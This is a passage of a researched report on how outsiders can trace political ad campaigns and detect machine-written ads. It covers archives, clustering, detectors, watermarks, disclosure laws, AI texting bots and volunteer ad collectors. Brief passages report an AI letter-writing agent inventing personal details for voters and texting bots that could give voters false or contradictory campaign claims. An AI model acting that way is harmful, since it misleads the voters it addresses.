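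In a smaller follow-up in May 2024, researchers collected ads that contained keywords such as "Ukraine" or "European Union" and then applied the same approach (AI Forensics, *Meta Pro-Russian Ads Campaigns*, 2024). *Unchecked Political Ads* (2024), by CheckFirst, a Finnish research company that worked with them, reports at least 275 ads that reached 3,075,063 accounts in Italy, France, Germany and Poland in less than four weeks. Keywords make the search much smaller, and ads about Ukraine usually name the country. They work less well for a message like the nurses' rewording, which never mentions "fuel" or "tax".

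### Sorting archived ads with language models

More recent studies have used language models to sort ads, though mostly by subject. Brady and Islam (2025), in *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs*, collected 8,047 American ads that ran on Meta's platforms in October 2024. They converted the texts to embeddings and found 73 dense clusters of at least 15 similar ads, containing 4,510 ads in total. A small language model read five typical ads from each cluster and either reused an existing topic name or invented a new one. This produced 15 topics, such as abortion, education and the economy.

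The topics reveal little about who is behind the ads. Fifteen clusters shared the label "economy", and one of the examples was an attack on a candidate for the Iowa legislature. Brady and Islam also removed near-duplicates before clustering. This keeps one much-repeated ad from dominating a study of topics, but it discards the information needed to trace versions. The best of the four classifiers they tried for assigning topics to individual ads agreed with human labels only 60 percent of the time. Today's models are far more capable than the small one in this study, but even perfect topic labels would still group Fair Roads with the truckers.

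Language models do well when the question is specific. Capozzi (2025), in *The Direct Democracy Paradox*, gave GPT-4o the texts of Swiss political ads and descriptions of upcoming referendums and asked which vote, if any, each ad concerned and which side it took. A manual check of 100 answers found no mistakes, which suggests an error rate of at most about 3 percent. Removing blank and duplicate texts reduced Capozzi's dataset from 34,559 ads to 13,324, which gives a rough idea of how repetitive real political ads are.

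In a test closer to identifying a sponsor, Capozzi trained a simple statistical model to predict which of six parties had run an ad. The model used the ad's topics and the age and gender of the people who saw it, but not the wording or the page name. Given one ad from a party and one from a rival, it ranked them correctly 76 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the party. But when it picked one party for each ad, it was right for 78 percent of ads from the right-wing SVP and only 8 percent of those from the centrist Die Mitte. It attributed about a third of Die Mitte's ads to the SVP.

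Topics and audiences therefore give some information about the sponsor, mainly when a party has distinctive issues and supporters. But choosing among six known parties is much easier than finding an unknown sponsor among thousands. To train the model, Capozzi also had to label 1,224 pages by hand, because their names often didn't reveal the party behind them.

Ads with reliable funding statements would allow a more direct test. Researchers could hide the statements, group the ads by meaning and check how often a group included ads from different payers. The random pairs in Viginum's test could not reveal this error.

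Language models might also help by extracting details instead of topics. If Fair Roads gave a model one set of facts for all 1,000 versions, many versions might repeat the same unusual claim, such as that the tax would cost a commuter $412 a year. A shared figure is better evidence of a common source than a shared opinion, though two groups could have taken it from the same published study.

### Links that survive rewording

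An ad also has features that stay the same when its text changes. Each of these can link versions of the ad, but it can link unrelated ads too.

| Shared feature | When it fails to link a sponsor's versions | When it links unrelated ads |
|---|---|---|
| Funding statement | The sponsor uses several names, or the ad has no statement | Two payers have the same name, or one uses another's |
| Web address | Each version leads to a different site | Many campaigns use the same fundraising service |
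| Image or video | Each version has new pictures | Advertisers buy the same stock photo |
| Timing | The sponsor spreads out the versions | Every campaign advertises before an election |

Funding statements are the easiest evidence to use, and they are usually enough to link an honest sponsor's ads once researchers have merged different spellings. They failed for the 23 pages because each page gave its own name as the payer. Web addresses are often more useful when a sponsor is hiding, since a campaign that wants donations, signatures or readers has to send people to a website. The Doppelgänger ads led to imitation news sites, and investigators used the sites' addresses to connect the ads.

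Images link ads in the same way as text. Software can reduce a picture to a short code that barely changes when someone crops or recolors it, and then look for codes that nearly match. In Hungary, researchers followed the campaign from one ad to the next through the repeated videos on the "Dog Adventures" page. An image generator could produce a different nurse and a different gas pump for every version, so images can lose this link as easily as text can. Comparing images across an archive is also harder because Meta does not allow bulk downloads of archived ads.

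Timing is weak evidence on its own, but it can support other evidence. In the Venezuelan data, the accounts that defended the businessman were all set up within six days of each other and posted during the same hours each evening. For political ads, a shared start date is stronger evidence in a quiet month than in the last week of October, when advertising is heavy.

Even a sponsor with many versions of an ad is easier to trace if it runs many of them from each page. If Fair Roads spreads 1,000 versions evenly over 20 pages, the ads can be sorted by page name into 20 groups of 50. Pairing each ad on one page with each ad on another gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, and a single reused picture or address is enough to connect the two pages. If each pair independently has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing such a feature, the chance of at least one link is 1 − 0.999^2500, or about 92 percent. This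 advantage disappears with one ad per page. Many Doppelgänger pages were used once and then dropped, although their names followed a recognizable pattern that gave investigators another link.

Most of these methods group ads without identifying who paid for them. In the Doppelgänger case, that identification came from outside the archive. Meta, which can see the accounts behind its ads, attributed the operation to two Russian companies in 2022, and the EU sanctioned them in July 2023. Internal documents later leaked from one of the companies, the Social Design Agency, included 480 screenshots of Facebook's ad management tool. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) combined the screenshots with more than 8,000 ads that researchers had already detected. It estimated that the agency's ads had received over 123,000 clicks and earned Meta at least $338,000 in the EU after the sanctions took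 effect.

Researchers can't count on a leak for every campaign, but Meta doesn't need one. In 2020, Edelson and colleagues recommended that Facebook cluster ads itself, so that a decision about one ad would trigger a review of similar ones. In 2024, Bouchaud and colleagues argued that simple rules would let Meta spot the campaign's new pages before their ads ran. Meta could also check whether the ads in a group came from the same account or payment card, which would separate Fair Roads from the truckers much more reliably than comparing the wording of their ads.

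## Telling whether a language model wrote an ad

Grouping ads by similar wording or meaning doesn't show whether a language model wrote them, because ads written by people can also be similar. Outsiders can check for an AI label, which appears when the advertiser declares that it used AI, or run the text through a detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote it. Neither works well for the wording of ads, because Google's and Meta's disclosure rules cover pictures, video and sound but not written text, and detectors need more text than many ads contain.

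Knowing that a model wrote an ad would do little to identify the sponsor, because so many campaigns use the same tools. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a survey in which 83 percent of American political professionals said they used AI for work at least once a week. Knowing that a model wrote an ad would be more useful for measuring how many campaigns use models to write many versions of the same ad, for which there is still no good count.

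### What Google and Meta require

A Google rule that took effect in mid-November 2023 requires verified election advertisers to disclose synthetic images, video or audio that misleadingly depict real or realistic-looking people or events, according to *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023). The rule exempts changes that don't affect the ad's claims. Axios' *Google to require disclosure for AI in election ads* (2023) gives the example of adjusting a photo's size or color.

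Since July 2024, advertisers have made this declaration by ticking a box in their campaign settings (Google, *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)*, 2024). According to RTTNews' *Google updates policy about election ads with digitally altered content*, Google then adds the label itself to ads in smartphone feeds, ads in YouTube's short videos and ads that play within other videos, but advertisers must write their own notice for every other format, such as "this image is computer-generated".

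Meta has required similar disclosures for political ads since 2024. Its policy now covers certain realistic media made with other companies' AI tools. In Meta's archive, the label is a small gray line that reads "digitally created".

Google's and Meta's rules cover media that a viewer could mistake for a recording of a real event, so they leave out written text. If Fair Roads Ohio illustrated 1,000 machine-written texts with a realistic AI-made picture of a tired nurse, Meta might require a label on all 1,000 ads, but it would do the same if a person had written the texts.

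Google's labeling rule applies only to election ads, so a fuel-tax ad that falls outside Google's definition of an election ad does not seem to need a label, even if its video is entirely synthetic.

A missing AI label is hard to interpret. The advertiser may have used no AI, used it only for the text, considered the changes too minor to matter, or ignored the labeling rule.

### What state laws cover

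No federal rule requires a disclaimer when a political ad uses AI, according to *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), a release from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. In October 2026 Representative Shontel Brown proposed a bill that would require simulated or altered video and audio of candidates to carry either the words "AI Disclaimer" or a symbol modeled on the copyright sign.

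Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, counted 26 states that passed laws between 2019 and 2025 banning deceptive AI content in elections or requiring its disclosure. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reported restrictions in at least 29 states during 2026.

Most of these states require disclosure instead of banning the content, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. California requires political committees to use the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." Minnesota prohibits circulating unauthorized deepfakes of candidates to hurt a candidate or influence an election, even with a label. A 2019 Texas law makes it a misdemeanor to publish a deceptive deepfake video for the same purposes within 30 days of an election, according to KEYT, a California television station.

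Nearly all the disclosure laws apply only to "materially deceptive" content. Oregon's test, for example, is whether a reasonable person would get a materially different impression than from "the unaltered, original version of the image, audio recording or video recording". This test does not fit newly written ad text, because there is no original to compare it with. Most state laws also apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election, so a campaign could test its versions in the spring, before the laws apply. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no court cases clarifying which uses the laws cover.

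Washington State requires candidates and committees that spend money on ads with synthetic media to report their vendors, the amounts they paid and information about the target audience. These reports connect the use of AI to an intended audience, which the labels on Google and Meta do not do, but the requirement still applies only to synthetic media and not to ordinary text.

Voters may not learn much from AI labels, even when the law requires them. Ken Paxton, a Republican candidate for the US Senate in Texas, published a video that showed his primary opponent dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. The notice about AI came at the end (Texas Tribune, 2026). Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, told NPR (Jackson, 2026) that voters typically don't notice disclaimers in ads. He would prefer laws that address deception whether the advertiser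 uses AI, Photoshop or an actor.

Campaigns also have a reason to avoid labeling ads as AI-generated. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a recent experiment in which voters who learned that a candidate's materials were made with AI found the candidate less authentic and less trustworthy.

### Searching for labels by hand

In July 2024 two university research centers and the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants began collecting examples of AI use in American campaigns. According to *Launching the AI Political Archive* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2024), the organizers wanted to look beyond famous deepfakes to ordinary uses in state and local races. They planned to gather examples through their own research and from consultants willing to share their work.

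Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta reported in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections, we're still working* (March 2025) that they had collected 71 examples, many of which had already been in the national news. Consultants submitted very few, perhaps because voters dislike the use of AI, so research assistants did most of the collecting. They went through political ads in Meta's and Google's archives one at a time, looking for the label's gray line. They also exported the data to search it by keyword, but the exported files did not include the label.

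The examples included video ads on Meta for which county and state campaigns had disclosed the use of AI, a deepfake in an attack ad on X, and a voter pamphlet reportedly drafted with help from a language model. Three other collections, by Wired, Rest of World and the German Marshall Fund, each had fewer than 100 examples. A team at Purdue University had collected just under 500, but these went back to 2017 and included posts by ordinary users.

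These totals reflect the search more than how much campaigns used AI. People could see the label on an individual ad, but the data used to study millions of ads omitted it. Brennen and colleagues thought adding one yes-or-no field to the data would fix this.

The problem appears to remain on Meta. Its documentation of archived ad fields, described earlier, has no entry for AI. In November 2026 Gueorguieva and colleagues also wrote that researchers could not automate a search for altered material in Meta's and Google's archives, but they relied on Brennen's experience rather than a new test.

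A yes-or-no field would make labeled ads easy to count, but it would have the same limits as the label. It would read "no" for an ad in which AI wrote only the text.

### Text detectors and watermarks

A text detector checks for features typical of a language model's writing, such as certain word choices and sentence patterns. Gueorguieva and colleagues used Pangram, a commercial detector that labels each text "AI", "Human" or "Mixed" and scores it from 0, for no AI assistance, to 1, for a text that AI wrote entirely.

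Style is easier to judge in a long text. Pangram needs at least 70 tokens (the words and parts of words that language models work with), or about 50 English words, and it does best with more than 100 words of complete sentences. The Fair Roads ad about the drive home has 16 words and the rewording for nurses has 21, so Pangram could not assess either one.

Joining several short ads would give a detector enough text, but researchers would already have to know that the ads belonged together. The combined text would also be a string of slogans instead of continuous prose, and it is unclear how well a detector would classify it.

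Families of longer ads are easier to classify, because a detector can judge each version separately. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. If a sponsor runs ten versions of an ad and a model wrote them all, the detector will almost certainly flag at least five. If people wrote them all, the chance of five or more flags is about one in 40 million. These figures assume that the detector's errors are independent, but a consultant who writes in a formulaic style could produce ten texts that the detector flags for the same reason.

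A watermark is a signal that the maker of an AI tool builds into its output so that software can recognize it later. In one common method for text, a secret rule divides the vocabulary in half for each word the model writes, and the model chooses words from one half, the favored half, more often. Watermarked writing might use favored words three quarters of the time, compared with about half the time in ordinary writing.

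The watermark is also harder to detect in a short text. In a 16-word ad, it would produce about 12 favored words instead of eight, but nearly 4 percent of ordinary 16-word texts would have 12 or more by chance. In a 160-word text, it would produce about 120, and the chance that ordinary writing would have that many is less than one in a billion.

A watermark also works only if the model's maker adds it and lets others check for it. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect that requiring AI companies to do this would be difficult. For deepfakes, a Colorado law requires metadata that identifies the tool and the date and time of creation. Such metadata is attached to a file, so it suits videos and images better than a line of text in an ad.

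### AI in the material of 12,977 candidates

Gueorguieva and colleagues applied a detector to American campaigns. They listed 12,977 candidates for Congress, state legislatures, governor, attorney general and mayor between 2023 and 2025, and collected text and images from campaign websites, X accounts and an archive of political emails. They found websites for 8,171 candidates and X accounts for 4,246, and the emails were far fewer. They did not study archived ads or videos.

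| Material | Items checked | Share flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Website text | 12,206 | 7.5% |
| Text of X posts | 15,714 | 8.2% |
| Emails | 2,076 | 3.7% |
| All text | 29,996 | 7.6% |
| All images | 104,562 | 6.1% |

The text figures count anything that Pangram labeled "AI" or "Mixed", so they include drafts that a person wrote and a model helped revise. The researchers removed texts under 70 tokens, which excluded the X posts most similar in length to a typical ad. The remaining X posts averaged 125 tokens.

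AI use rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and state legislatures. Challengers used more AI than incumbents, whose scores were about 20 percent lower on average. The data ends in 2025, before spending on AI-made ads grew quickly during the midterm campaign, so the current share may be well above 7.6 percent.

Candidates almost never disclosed AI use. The researchers searched the website text for acknowledgments and found only one, "this website contains content created with artificial intelligence", which didn't specify which content. They also checked a random sample of 505 X posts with images that their software had flagged, and found no disclosure by either the candidate or the platform.

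The result for images is less certain because the image checker, a general-purpose model called GPT-5.4-mini, made many mistakes. In a test on 340 images, half of them made with AI, it agreed with the existing labels 78.3 percent of the time. It missed about 56 of the 170 AI images and wrongly flagged about 18 of the other 170.

If the checker's false alarm rate had been the same on the campaign images as in the test, it would have flagged more than 10,000 of them even if none were made with AI. It flagged about 6,400, so its error rate on campaign images must have been lower, but nobody knows by how much. The 6.1 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how many images campaigns made with AI. Some of the 505 images without a disclosure may have been ordinary photographs that didn't need one.

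The researchers also compared their results with campaign finance reports. Of the candidates whose material they had checked, 129 had reported paying for AI tools. The software flagged nothing from 48 percent of them. (Another passage of the paper says that it flagged material from 54 percent, which does not quite fit.) This doesn't show that the detectors missed half of the AI users, because the most common purchases were Prompt.io, Calltime AI, Grammarly, Otter AI and OpenAI's products, and most of these tools help with outreach or logistics. Only four candidates had paid for tools that could generate images or graphics. Spending reports are also incomplete, since a candidate who uses a free chatbot has nothing to report.

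Across all races, candidates in states with AI laws did not use measurably less AI than other candidates. Federal candidates in those states used slightly less, but Gueorguieva and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the laws changed anyone's behavior. A large effect would have been surprising, because the laws mostly concern deceptive media, while the study counted every kind of AI text and image.

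### How often a flag is right

A detector's flags become less reliable when machine-written texts are rare. If a share p of the texts comes from a model, and the detector catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, the share of flags that are right is:

c × p / (c × p + f × (1 − p))

The table gives counts for 10,000 texts, using the same detector as before, which catches 90 percent of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written ones. These rates are illustrative, not measurements of Pangram.

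| Share written by a model | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6% | 684 | 92 | 88% |
| 3% | 270 | 97 | 74% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |

The number of false flags barely changes from row to row because humans wrote nearly all the texts in each one. As the number of machine-written texts falls, false flags make up a larger share of all flags.

The study's 7.6 percent is the share of texts that Pangram flagged, which may differ from the share that models wrote. At the rates in the table, a flagged share of 7.6 percent implies that models wrote about 7.4 percent of the texts. For emails, a flagged share of 3.7 percent implies that models wrote about 3 percent, and about a quarter of the flags would be wrong.

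The false-flag rate matters most when AI text is rare. If the detector wrongly flagged one human text in 1,000, 90 percent of its flags would be right even when models wrote only 1 percent of the texts. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite evaluations that found low false-flag rates for Pangram. Other work they cite suggests that current detectors rarely flag human writing but sometimes miss AI text that imitates a real author. If that is true of political texts, most flags are reliable and the study's figure is more likely too low than too high.

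Even a low error rate produces many mistakes across a whole archive. Meta's archive has more than 18 million American entries. If people wrote nearly all of them, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-written ads would produce about 180,000 false flags. Researchers can correct for these errors when they estimate a total, as in the email example, but the correction doesn't show which ads were wrongly flagged. A flag alone is therefore poor grounds for accusing a sponsor. Gueorguieva and colleagues say they did not aim to classify individual documents with certainty.

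### The AI ads of the 2026 midterms

The best-known figures on AI in the 2026 campaign come from the Wesleyan Media Project, which counted ads made at least partly with AI. Its staff followed news reports of AI ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and looked for signs of AI in the ads they were already tracking. They covered broadcast television, streaming television and digital ads, and took estimates of the spending on each from AdImpact, a company that tracks advertising.

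The project published its first count in May, in Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and updated it in September and October. The last figure in the table comes from Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, a short item that credits the fact-checking organization Poynter and does not name who did the counting. It puts the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which fits Wesleyan's estimate of less than $50,000 for that year.

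| Date of count | Ads | Spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| October 11 | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% |
| November 12 | Not given | $187 million | Not given |

The share of ads with a disclaimer fell as the count grew. If Wesleyan never removed ads from its list, about 35 of the 131 ads added between May and September had a disclaimer (27 percent), compared with about nine of the 56 added later (16 percent). Campaigns may have become less willing to disclose their use of AI, or Wesleyan's staff may have become better at finding ads without a disclaimer.

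The share of all AI-made ads with a disclaimer is probably lower than 27 percent. Wesleyan could find labeled ads by searching for the label, but it could find unlabeled ones only if a reporter or staff member noticed them. The figure also doesn't show how many advertisers broke the law, because there is no federal rule, some states have no law, and many state laws apply only to deceptive media shortly before an election. AI uses in these ads ranged from replacing stock footage of a handshake to imitating a candidate, according to Rogelberg.

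The 220 ads that Wesleyan counted also cost far more than small-audience versions, at an average of about $620,000 each compared with $40 for a Fair Roads version. In *Postmortem of AI ads*, a report for NPR, Javaid (2026) expects the data that AI companies gathered during this campaign to help serve future ads to "hyper-specific audiences". Wesleyan's methods would probably miss such ads if the AI wrote only the text, because the ads would have no AI disclaimer to search for and no strange-looking images for staff to notice, and reporters would be unlikely to write about an ad that reached a few hundred people.

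## Messages outside the archives, and collections made without the platforms

An ad archive covers only messages that someone pays a platform to show as ads. Campaigns also reach voters through other channels, and a language model can write a separate message for each recipient. The public has little or nothing to search in most of these channels.

| Channel | What the public can look up |
|---|---|
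| Letters and mailers | No general collection |
| Text messages and direct messages | A few small collections of texts that recipients saved |
| Emails | The Archive of Political Emails |
| Unpaid posts | The post itself, until someone deletes it |
| Paid influencers | The post, but often not the payment |
| Conversations with chatbots | A few sets of conversations that researchers have published |
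| Scripts for canvassers and phone callers | No general collection |

Researchers have tried to fill some of the gaps and check the archives by collecting messages without the platforms' help. They recruit volunteers who share the ads they see, or use software that visits websites and records the ads there.

### A different letter for every voter

The best-documented case of a campaign writing a different message for each person involved paper letters. In May 2026 David Kloiber, a Democrat running for Congress in Kentucky, sent letters to tens of thousands of voters, each tailored to the recipient's work, neighborhood and voting history (Government Technology's *Congressional Candidate Uses AI to Write to Thousands*). One recipient, a translator of Greek tragedies, got a letter praising her translations and her program that gives books to families.

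Kloiber and a friend built the software, which gathered details about each voter from voter files and the web, replaced the name with a number, and passed the rest to an AI agent that imitated Kloiber's writing. The agent wrote a letter that tied the voter's circumstances to one of a handful of bills Kloiber planned to file, and the software put the name back in. The electricity cost about $500, and the whole mailing cost a little under $50,000. If there were 30,000 letters, each cost about $1.65, including less than two cents for electricity.

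Neither man read every letter. One recipient complained that his letter thanked his wife for her service as a nurse, though she had never been one. The letters did not mention AI, and they probably didn't have to, since Kentucky's few rules on AI in campaigns cover only imitations of real people in audio or video.

The letters became news because recipients talked to reporters and posted about them online. But a reporter who wanted to know whether Kloiber had promised nurses and teachers different things would have had to collect the letters from recipients.

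### Text messages that answer back

NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes companies that train bots to text voters in a candidate's style. A person usually writes the first text, and the bot takes over if the voter replies. The bots also record what voters say they want, and campaigns use this information in later messages.

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, using software from the company Convos. The text introduced the sender as a virtual assistant and invited questions. More than 10,000 people replied, just under 1 percent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million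 texts in the first half of 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

These numbers come from the sellers, whose clients often prefer not to be named. But one client, Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used the chatbots to hear from more voters.

Any of a million recipients can show the first text to a reporter, but the conversations that follow are much harder to find. If a bot told one voter that a candidate would repeal the fuel tax and told another that he would keep it, neither voter would know about the contradiction, and only the company would have both conversations. Nathan Rifkin, who runs a texting company for progressive campaigns, told NPR that a bot could give false information, or that users could lead it into saying horrific things in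 the candidate's voice. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose a bot in its first message, which helps the recipient but doesn't create a public copy of the conversation.

### Emails, posts and chatbots

Email has the best public record. The Archive of Political Emails, run by the Defending Democracy Together Institute, lets anyone search the full text of campaign emails and see a screenshot of each one (*Recently Launched Political E-Mail Archive Worth a Look*). It was still collecting in late 2025, and Gueorguieva and colleagues used its emails to look for AI-written text. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023) describes an older set of 300,000 emails from the 2020 election cycle.

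An email archive still contains only what campaigns send to its addresses. Virginia Tech's *Researchers investigate how political campaigns use and abuse email addresses* (2025) reports that test accounts that had donated to a candidate received about two and a half times as many emails as accounts that had not. An archive whose accounts never donate would miss many of those emails. The problem is older than language models. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, collected 1,703 emails from Barack Obama's campaign and 446 from Mitt Romney's to track how each message varied between recipients.

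Collections of text messages are much smaller. Cheek (2025) published 580 texts that one person received from Democratic-aligned groups over 11 months of the 2024 campaign.

Unpaid posts are public, but researchers have lost tools for studying them in bulk. Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, during the 2024 campaign, and X made its data far more expensive (Tech Policy Press' *There Is More Online Election Discourse Than Ever, But Researchers See Less*). *Candidata* (Brown, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) saved posts by candidates in the 2024 federal elections, but not by their supporters. When a campaign pays an influencer instead of the platform, the post may never become an ad. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, found gaps in how platform policies and campaign finance law treat such posts. EU law goes further, as the next section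 explains.

Chatbots on campaign websites leave no public record of what they tell visitors. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, and Super PACs* describes one on the website of Collin Allred, a Democrat running for the House in Texas. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that three candidates for the Pennsylvania legislature used AI to answer questions for a voter guide in 2024.

Voters also ask general chatbots about politics, and campaigns cannot buy or write those answers. Some campaigns now use a tool called Campsight to monitor what ChatGPT and Google's AI tell people about them, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026). *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studied political questions in published datasets of chatbot conversations, but the people in those datasets are not a representative sample of the country.

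Campaign finance reports cover every channel, but they list payments instead of messages. Allred's reports show $191.88 for Otter.ai, a transcription service. Kloiber generated his letters mostly on his own computer, so his reports may not list any payments for AI.

### Volunteers who share the ads they see

In September 2017, before Facebook had an archive, ProPublica released a browser extension called the Political Ad Collector. Volunteers installed it and used Facebook as usual. The extension copied the text and picture of each ad, then opened the ad's menu and copied Facebook's explanation of why the volunteer was seeing it. Software identified ads that were probably political and added them to a public database.

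This method records the version of an ad that a person received and part of the reason they saw it, neither of which appears in Facebook's archive. ProPublica reported that by January 2019 the project had more than 16,000 participants and 100,000 political ads. The project regularly found political ads that Facebook's archive had missed, including ads from four groups that month.

Facebook asked ProPublica to shut the project down in 2018. In January 2019 it changed its website so that software could no longer click the button that showed the targeting explanation. This stopped ProPublica's tool and similar ones from Mozilla and the British group Who Targets Me. Facebook said it was protecting users from plugins that could expose their information. ProPublica pointed out that software could still like pages and click on ads, actions that bots exploit.

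The Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, took over the extension and had it running again by June 2019, according to Nieman Lab (2019). Researchers at New York University then expanded it into Ad Observer, which they launched in March 2020 for Facebook and YouTube.

### Facebook and the Ad Observer researchers

Two weeks before the 2020 election, Facebook sent Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, who led the project, a letter demanding that they stop using Ad Observer and take down their results. Negotiations failed, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts.

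Facebook gave its reasons in Clark (2021), *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*. It said the extension copied data without permission, evaded its detection systems, and collected information about people who had never installed it. It also cited its privacy program under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. It said the researchers had turned down a safer and more complete alternative, Facebook's own data on ad targeting before the 2020 election.

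Edelson replied in The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021) that the people who had not consented were advertisers, whose pages are public. She added that Facebook had left the extension alone, which made little sense if the extension endangered privacy. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted in *Researchers, NYU, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook's Effort to Squelch Independent Research* that the shutdown came hours after Edelson told Facebook that her team was studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the Capitol. The timing suggests that this research may have prompted the shutdown, but the dispute was already more than a year old.

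The FTC rejected the legal part of Facebook's argument within days. Samuel Levine, the acting head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research and that the company had already acknowledged its error. The alternative data covered far more ads than volunteers could collect, but it was poorly suited to finding versions shown to small audiences because it omitted ads with fewer than 100 impressions.

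The shutdown did the most harm by cutting the researchers off from Facebook's archive. Edelson said her 16,000 volunteers saw only a very small fraction of the ads on Facebook, so the project's public website drew mainly on archive data. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got data through the project also lost access. Volunteers' data is most useful when researchers can compare it with the platform's, and a platform can prevent that comparison by closing its archive to the researchers, even if the volunteers keep collecting ads.

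### What still runs in 2026

Ad Observer has largely stopped. Chrome's extension store still listed it in March 2026, but it had last been updated there in November 2022 (Online Political Transparency Project's *Ad Observer*). The Firefox version had 556 users in June 2026. In a review on Mozilla's site, one user quotes a notice from the university that it was mothballing the related website for lack of money (*Reviews for Ad Observer*). ProPublica last updated its public database in 2020.

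Who Targets Me still offers its extension, which more than 100,000 people have installed since its launch, though the number of active users is probably much lower. The extension can collect ads from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, but only on computers, because the group considers the methods for monitoring phone apps too intrusive.

The Australian Ad Observatory, a university project, collects ads on phones with an app that records only the ads on the screen. During Australia's 2025 federal election, the project paid more than 100 people to install the app, which captured over 22,000 ads from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok (QUT (2026)). According to *Charting the Rise of Third-Party Social Media Advertising* (Bruns (2025)), political ads made up 5 percent of the ads captured on Facebook, 2 percent on Instagram and almost none on TikTok. The collection therefore holds at most about 1,100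 political ads, mostly from the last days of the campaign, but it still showed the prominence of outside groups with names like "Mums for Nuclear".

In the United States, the National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University has collected browsing data from about 10,000 people since November 2022, of whom 2,000 to 3,000 are active now. The data includes the ads in Google and Bing search results. Only academic researchers can apply to use the data.

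### Crawling websites

A crawler, a program that automatically opens web pages and saves what it finds, can collect ads without volunteers or permission from an ad platform. Yoshikawa and Roesner (2025) used one to study the 2024 American election in *Exploring Political Ads on News and Media Websites*. They also sought data from Meta's archive, but Meta rejected their application three times, despite valid identification, and then asked for a notarized letter.

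Their crawler visited 745 news and media websites 13 times between October 4 and November 7, 2024, from Seattle and through internet addresses in Los Angeles and Atlanta. It recognized ads with a list made for ad blockers and took a screenshot of each. The researchers extracted the text, grouped the ads by topic with two models, and checked by hand the ads that both models placed in political groups. They also added other political ads they happened to notice.

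The crawl collected 15,110 ads, about 1.6 per visit. At least 315 of them, or 2.1 percent, were political, compared with 3.9 percent in the team's similar study of 2020. The share may be lower because advertisers moved to social media or because ad networks became better at recognizing crawlers. The true number for 2024 is probably higher than 315, because the software often misread text in images and nobody checked every ad. The count also includes repeats of the same ad.

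Of these ads, 39 percent promoted political news or media, and many were clickbait. One invited readers to "take a look at the repulsive home of JD Vance" and led to an article that did not mention him. Ads about voter eligibility, some warning that voting without citizenship is a crime, made up a quarter of the political ads in Atlanta, but none appeared in Seattle. The two cities' crawls were almost four weeks apart, so timing may explain part of the difference.

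The crawler started each visit with a clean browser profile and no browsing history, so it could see ads aimed at a city or at readers of a particular website, but not ads targeted using a person's past behavior or a contact list. If Fair Roads Ohio sent its fuel-tax message to a list of nurses, the crawler would never receive it. The method is better suited to finding kinds of political advertising that archives leave out than to finding versions of a message shown to small audiences. Location was also unreliable. The Los Angeles crawl returned many ads in Hebrew, possibly because of how ad networks had classified the Israeli proxy company's addresses, and the researchers left that crawl out of most comparisons.

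### What 10,000 volunteers would see

Volunteers do receive targeted ads, so the question is how many of them a project needs. Suppose 10,000 volunteers stand for 200 million adults, one in every 20,000. A sponsor runs 1,000 versions of a message, and each reaches 1,000 different people. The chance that at least one volunteer sees a given version is:

P = 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.049

Each version therefore has about a 5 percent chance of appearing in the collection. But with 1,000 versions, about 49 will appear on average, and it is practically certain that at least one will. The volunteers can reveal that the family exists, but they will miss about 951 of its versions.

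The result depends heavily on the number of volunteers. The other volunteer numbers below match those of the projects described above, though these projects differ in the ads they can record.

| Volunteers | Chance of catching a given version | Versions caught out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 556 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 2,500 | 1.2% | 12 |
| 10,000 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 16,000 | 7.7% | 77 |

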